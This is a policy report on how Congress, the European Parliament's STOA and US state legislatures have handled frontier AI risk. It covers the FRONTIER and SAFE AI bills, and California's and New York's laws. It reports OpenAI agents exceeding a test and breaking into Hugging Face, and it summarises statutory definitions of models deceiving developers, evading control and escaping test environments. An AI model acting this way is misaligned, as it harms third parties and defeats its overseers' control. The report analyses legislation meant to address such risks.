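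STOA's *What if generative AI is reaching its limits* (2025), published in November, argued that more data and computing power might not fix the weaknesses of current models. It suggested that other approaches could give Europe an advantage, but that excitement about artificial general intelligence might be drawing money and attention away from them. The following April, Anthropic limited a new model to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An MEP who had taken the paper as a forecast would have been poorly prepared for this. STOA has also looked at what AI can do for democracy, at a June 2026 workshop on tools to help citizens follow EU policy, described in the European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026).

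### Specialists on outside salaries

A congressional office that cannot afford an AI specialist can often get one through a fellowship. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships since 1973 that place scientists in Congress, usually for a year, while a scientific society or another sponsor pays them. TechCongress, founded in 2015 and funded by foundations, has placed more than a hundred engineers and other technologists in similar fellowships in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, specialises in AI and other emerging technologies. Dozens of its fellows have worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

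A fellow drafts questions, meets lobbyists and comments on bills much as a permanent aide would, at no cost to the office. The obvious weakness is that an outside funder pays the fellow. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows. Some of them worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has long treated human extinction through AI as a serious possibility.

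Critics told Politico that this money was pushing Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also said that strict licensing of frontier models, which is popular among people worried about extinction, could protect the leading AI companies from competition, and that the foundation had personal and financial ties to some of those companies. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk, that its funders had no say in the selection and that fellows took instructions from the offices where they worked.

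The reply addresses direct control better than it addresses selection. A programme that advertises to people already interested in advanced AI may attract many who fear it, even if no one screens applicants for that view. However, Politico had much stronger evidence of who paid the fellows than of any change they had made to a bill. The members of Congress who took on the fellows also knew they were outsiders, and were free to ignore their advice.

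Funding from technology companies raises the same problem as funding from donors worried about extinction. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that turned down every fellow whose sponsor had a stake in AI policy would often have to do without a specialist.

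### A rare catastrophe: asteroids

The House Science Committee has dealt before with a hazard that was very unlikely in any given year but potentially disastrous. In 1989, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed close to Earth, and nobody noticed it until it was moving away. The next year, the committee told NASA to hold expert workshops on how to detect and deflect such objects. It reasoned that a small chance of an enormous disaster justified some preparation, and it did not wait for experts to agree on the probability.

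The detection workshop, led by the astronomer David Morrison, reported in 1992. It concentrated on asteroids more than a kilometre wide, because an impact by one could ruin harvests around the world. It proposed six new telescopes that would find over 90% of these asteroids within 25 years, but Congress did not fund them. In July 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet strike Jupiter, and the committee asked NASA for a plan to find the same share within ten years. NASA adopted that target in 1998 and reached 90% around 2010, using mostly existing telescopes.

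By then Congress had set a harder target. In 2003 a NASA team had recommended extending the search to objects 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 gave the agency 15 years to find 90% of them. Congress named the provision after George Brown, who had chaired the science committee in the early 1990s and sat on OTA's board.

But the act was an authorisation, which did not itself provide money. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. In 2010 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that no administration had requested the necessary funds and that Congress had not provided them. Spending rose substantially in the following decade, but too late to meet the deadline of December 2020, when astronomers had found about 40% of the objects. The mandate still had some effect, because supporters of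 NEO Surveyor, a dedicated space telescope that NASA is now building, could point to a legal duty that NASA had not met.

A science committee could take the same first steps on AI risk by asking CAISI to convene experts, turning their advice into a target and writing the target into law. It could do this while the experts still disagreed about the odds of catastrophe. The asteroid case also suggests that appropriators could leave the target unfunded for years.

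The comparison with asteroid searches fails partly because nobody can estimate how many dangerous AI systems exist. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids of a given size exist, so they know roughly what share they have found. A law could require CAISI to test 90% of new frontier models, but CAISI could meet that target with tests that failed to detect the danger. Large asteroids also strike so rarely that a search can run decades late, probably without harm, while frontier models change within months.

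Asteroids also have no owners, so NASA could look for them without asking a company's permission or threatening anyone's profits. The search fell squarely within the House Science Committee's jurisdiction, so the committee never had to share the bill with Energy and Commerce.

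## How the US Congress has handled AI risk

By December 2026, Congress had spent three and a half years on hearings, forums and markups about advanced AI without passing a law that requires frontier developers to test their models or report accidents. Committees easily approved bills for research programmes and voluntary standards, often with no votes against, but party leaders did not bring those bills to a vote of the full chamber. Bills that would bind companies were held up by a dispute over whether federal law should override state law (preemption), which arose because several states had passed AI safety laws while Congress deliberated.

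### Hearings and reports, 2020 to 2025

The main federal law on AI is still the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress attached to that year's defence bill. The act deals mostly with research. It set up an office to coordinate federal AI research and directed NIST to write a voluntary framework that companies could use to manage AI risks.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senators began asking about larger dangers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same senators that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a licensing plan that September, but the Senate never voted on it. Schumer's nine closed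 forums that autumn, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios", did not lead to a law either.

In 2024 the House set up an AI task force with twelve members from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The task force's report that December made 89 recommendations and favoured small steps through existing agencies over a new regulator. Eighteen months later, Lieu helped lead the opposition to Obernolte's AI bill.

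By June 2025 members of Congress were discussing superintelligence in open session. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI should stay ahead, and several members asked whether anyone would be able to control the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he expected extremely powerful systems by about the end of 2026. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, urged Congress to prepare for superintelligence. The select committee cannot report bills, so members worried by what they heard had to pursue legislation through other committees.

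### The dispute over state laws

AI companies and many Republicans want one national standard. They argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would slow American companies down in competition with China. Their opponents reply that state laws are the country's only binding rules on frontier AI, and that a preemption clause could remove them without replacing them with anything as strong.

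In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it must affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose laws protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She soon abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

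The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed its own protections, which did not rule out a bill combining preemption with federal rules.

Supporters failed to attach preemption to the defence bill later that year. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump still needed Congress or the courts to do that.

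On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on Energy and Commerce, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to plan for risks before releasing a model and report serious safety incidents to CAISI, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. These developers would also have had to hire outside organisations, licensed by CAISI's director, to audit them twice a year, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

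The draft met opposition the same day. The House Democrats' AI commission, which Lieu leads with two colleagues, announced that it could not support a bill that "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, objected to the preemption clause, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

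Republican leaders did not rescue it. Scalise supported preemption but wanted Energy and Commerce to write the bill.

Trahan defended the trade by arguing that waiting had drawbacks too. She told reporters that she would not have started if she had not believed "that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Most states had no frontier AI law for the draft to displace, and their residents would have gained federal protection. But three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new problems, given that GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market three years before the draft came out.

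### Ten bills in one morning

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee marked up ten bills on AI. The most important was Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Department had changed the centre's name and mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could close it the same way. The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

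Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" for the work it would give CAISI and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in his June draft. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

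In the opening statement that House Science Committee Republicans published, the committee's chair, Brian Babin, suggested that CAISI might need more money than the amendments proposed. But he wanted to authorise it "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. He did not say what might undermine that progress, but a likely danger is that a fivefold increase would have reduced support for the bill among Republicans who oppose new spending.

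The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academic researchers access to computing power and data. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies. Other bills dealt with AI education, worker training, and research on how to tell where digital content came from.

Three of the bills would have NIST set up voluntary schemes: guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI, resources for documenting how a model works, and a system for tracking vulnerabilities and flaws in AI systems. The tracking system is the most relevant to AI risk, but a company that found a dangerous flaw in its model could keep it secret without penalty. Babin presented "voluntary consensus-based standards" as something the committee knew well, and using such standards also kept the bills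 within its jurisdiction.

Only two of the ten bills drew any votes against, one on AI literacy in schools and one on measuring the energy and water that data centres use. The bills met little opposition partly because some disagreements never came to a vote. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to look at how data centres affect the communities around them. She said she did not offer her amendment because the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole data centre bill if she did. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that nobody should assume an amendment would be considered.

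### What the FRONTIER Act would require

According to Capitol Releases, Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments on their draft and then turned its commerce provisions into a separate bill with narrower preemption. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party.

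The bill covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company's duties increase with its size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments; report critical safety incidents |
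| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The harm must result from the model helping someone build a weapon with assistance that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime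 without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write its own framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, how it protects the model from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for the framework. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. The company pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

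The largest developers must also hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their framework and precautions are good enough, because an auditor would have nothing to report if a company perfectly followed a weak framework. The verifier sends its assessment to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The government can revoke the verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the company failed to act. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

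The standard is fairly permissive. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage counts as a cost of $500 million, and a successful model's expected benefits could easily exceed that. The definition includes no method for weighing deaths against economic benefits. A stricter bill could have set a level of risk that no benefit would justify.

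**Incident reports.** A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and to any state attorney general who asks for them. Congress would get only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2028, so a committee that wanted to know about a particular incident would still have to write letters or issue a subpoena.

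**Emergency orders.** The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its development and internal use. According to the sponsors' own account, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on such grounds in any other way.

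Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Ignoring an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

**State laws.** The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks from frontier AI, undergo audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary names statutes in California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The clause is much narrower than the draft's three-year freeze on laws about developing AI, but it covers the subjects on which states had been ahead of Congress.

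The bill has two weaknesses that its sponsors could fix easily. First, the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Second, the bill would take effect slowly. The under secretary has 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If the department used all 180 days, no company would need a verifier until about eighteen months after the bill became law.

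### A break-in and a letter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that new House legislation would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, includes such a power.

The secretary might not have been able to use that power against OpenAI. The agents had caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the secretary would have had to find that they might soon do something much worse. The duty to report fits the incident better, because the bill counts any "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, whatever the damage. But the bill does not define the phrase, and a company's lawyers might argue that staff who could still switch an agent off had never lost control of it.

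Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, asked for a September markup and new language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

On 16 September ten House members, including Lieu, Obernolte and two of Obernolte's fellow Republicans, asked party leaders to respond to what they called "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Trahan organised the letter with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on House Science. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) quotes them as saying that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills and that the House could take up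 AI legislation immediately. Lieu and Obernolte had disagreed about preemption in June, but both signed this request for votes.

### Where the bills stopped

The day after the letter, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The table shows how far the main proposals had advanced.

| Proposal | Furthest point |
|---|---|
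| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft; parts became separate bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | Approved by House Science on 25 June; no floor vote by 17 September |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to two committees on 23 July; no markup by September |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Principles without bill text |
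| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December |

The CAISI bill stopped even though it had unanimous support in committee. The House often passes uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, and a bill with that much support would normally have a good chance. But the majority's leaders choose which bills go through this procedure, and they had little time before the election. The bill's sponsor had also said that its funding was unfinished.

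Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had combined the popular provisions on CAISI and the research programme with preemption and new duties for developers. Leaders who hoped to pass a large package had a reason to hold back the popular bills, because including them would make the package more attractive. Leaders did not give this as their reason for the delay, but it would explain why a bill that everybody on the committee supported did not reach the floor.

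Disagreement over preemption explains the FRONTIER Act's lack of progress better than scheduling does. Many Democrats would not accept preemption, which Republican leaders insisted on keeping. The bill's sponsors had found a compromise that six members could support, but they still needed one that could pass the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Cantwell and Cruz

The two senators with the most influence over a frontier AI bill were the leaders of the Commerce Committee, and they wanted different things.

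Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, published six principles on 7 October 2026. She wanted NIST to set safety standards for frontier models, including for loss of control and for agents that escape secure test environments. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The principles did not specify penalties, but an aide told Roll Call that they might be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

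This was a considerable change for Cantwell, who earlier in the year had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, that would have CAISI develop voluntary testing standards. Her principles also went beyond the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by calling for a federal body to write the standards that models would have to meet. Under the FRONTIER Act, each company writes its own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements.

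Cruz preferred to remove obstacles for companies. His SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let an AI company apply for a two-year exemption from federal rules that impede its product, with renewals for up to ten years. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. Roll Call reported that by October 2026 he was also talking about a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which sounds something like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. But he still wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

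The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill of his own, and Cantwell had no part in the negotiations.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. From January they will chair the committees, and Cantwell could lead Senate Commerce again. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills reach the floor, so they can end the kind of delay that held up the CAISI bill in the House.

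Democrats cannot pass a law alone. They would still need at least four Republican senators to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. A Democratic House could pass a strong AI bill in the spring, but it could then stall in the Senate, as the 2009 climate bill did.

The election changed what sponsors were willing to propose. On 19 November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer preempts stronger state laws. The bill still provides for outside verifiers and would still let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Dropping preemption removed the Democrats' main objection to her earlier work, but Obernolte, her partner on the original, is not a sponsor. Trahan has said they are still talking.

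The same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI (SAFE AI) Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also create fines for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said they were consulting the committees with jurisdiction before finishing the text. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

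The draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for harm to other people from their models' unintended actions. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require the company to keep humans involved in research. Hashim and his co-authors read this power as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

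They judge it the strongest of the current bills, but point out that most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most provisions would start in September 2028, though the secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a requirement would have sounded extreme in Congress a year earlier, but Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect give a legal basis to what the Trump administration already does.

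The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, but other Republicans may soon join. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in an article for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. But he also wanted those safeguards to let the country move fast, so he could still oppose a bill that lets CAISI slow a company down.

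In early December, most of the public attention in Congress was on the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Members of both parties questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it. Democrats were also planning to turn to AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Meanwhile, the White House was acting without Congress. Its SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a similar requirement in June, along with a licensing system, fines and reports to Congress. Had their proposal passed, a later president would have needed a new law to drop the requirement.

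## How US state legislatures have handled AI risk

While Congress argued about overriding state laws, three states enacted the country's only binding statutes on frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. None gives the state explicit power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

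California had tried to enact a much stricter law in 2024. The committees that studied these bills most closely usually made them clearer or tougher. Most of the cuts came later, in negotiations at the end of the session or with the governor.

### SB 1047, committee by committee

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, wrote the 2024 bill SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means that these campaign groups promoted it from outside the legislature. Its main hearings were before committees on judicial matters, privacy and spending, whose staff publish an analysis of each bill before the vote.

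The version of the bill that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April would have regulated models before developers trained them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or likely to perform as well as one that size. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million in damage through a cyberattack on infrastructure. It had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out such a capability needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

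A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' certificates every year. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The state's Chamber of Commerce called the duties infeasible and said the subject should be left to the federal government (CalChamber, 2024). The committee approved the bill anyway, and the Senate passed it in May, 32 to 1.

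By June the bill no longer covered a model based on performance alone, but only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A developer could also claim an exemption by certifying, before training a model, that it would be harmless. The Chamber pointed out that a company would have to train the model to find out whether it was harmless. The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted the objection and deleted the exemption. Every covered developer would now have to assess its models, a result the Chamber did not want.

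The committee's staff also found loopholes in the bill. A company could escape most of it by copying its own model onto other machines, because the copy counted as a "derivative" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The bill also told developers to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which arguably required them only to try. The committee made developers responsible for their own copies, replaced "refrain" with a prohibition, and made outside audits compulsory from 2028. For open-source developers, who give their models away and cannot switch off other people's copies, it narrowed the requirement to be able to shut a model down.

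The committee could not solve the problem of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The bill held the original developer responsible for a model until somebody fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but the company said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027 but did nothing else to address the problem.

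The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July. The industry won its largest concessions in August in the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. Anthropic had objected in particular to the Frontier Model Division and to the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, CoinGeek reported. Wiener accepted amendments based partly on the company's comments, according to Pluribus News. The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* shows that the amendments removed the division from the bill, made court orders against a developer harder to obtain and stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but other large developers still opposed it.

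Some members of Congress also opposed California's SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on House Science, warned state Senator Scott Wiener that companies might stop releasing models in California. On the day of the Appropriations vote, eight California Democrats in the US House told Governor Newsom they would support a veto. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office. The Senate approved the final text 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

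Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because of concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He had a point, and the bill's history strengthened it. The April text had covered any model that performed as well as the largest, but that test was replaced by the $100 million threshold, which spared smaller companies. Still, the objection does not explain the veto well, because a year later Newsom signed a law that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and places most of its duties on companies with large revenues, though it demands much less of them.

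### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), endorsed no particular bill but set out principles that legislators could use. Its approach became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the resulting law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and then checks their claims about those precautions. The resulting evidence is meant to help legislators write better rules later.

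Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put this approach into law. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework much like the one the federal FRONTIER Act later proposed, and the two bills define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way.

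The company must follow its framework, review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

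The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company can break the law by ignoring its own framework or by lying about catastrophic risk, but it can legally write a weak framework and follow it.

**Incidents.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI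 may have had no duty to report the break-in as a loss of control.

**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the disclosure rules. They can report to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees who discover a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

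**Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same amount for each day.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stronger. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and California's technology department can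 only recommend such changes to the legislature.

The final amendments appeared in print about a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations wanted further changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

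| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition; developer publishes its risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
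| Outside audit | Required | Optional |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the law secures "disclosure of intentions" rather than proof that a model is safe.

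Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrow scope, saying it lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. That is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which safety tests work, but it means waiting for something to go wrong, and the companies decide most of what the state will learn.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records that the Assembly first referred the bill to the Committee on Science and Technology, and that it was amended and returned to that committee once before the committee approved it. It then went to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that create penalties, and was amended again there.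 The science committee's influence is harder to trace than that of Bauer-Kahan's committee, because New York's committees do not publish comparable analyses.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A clause requiring outside evaluation had already met fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and was not in the final law.

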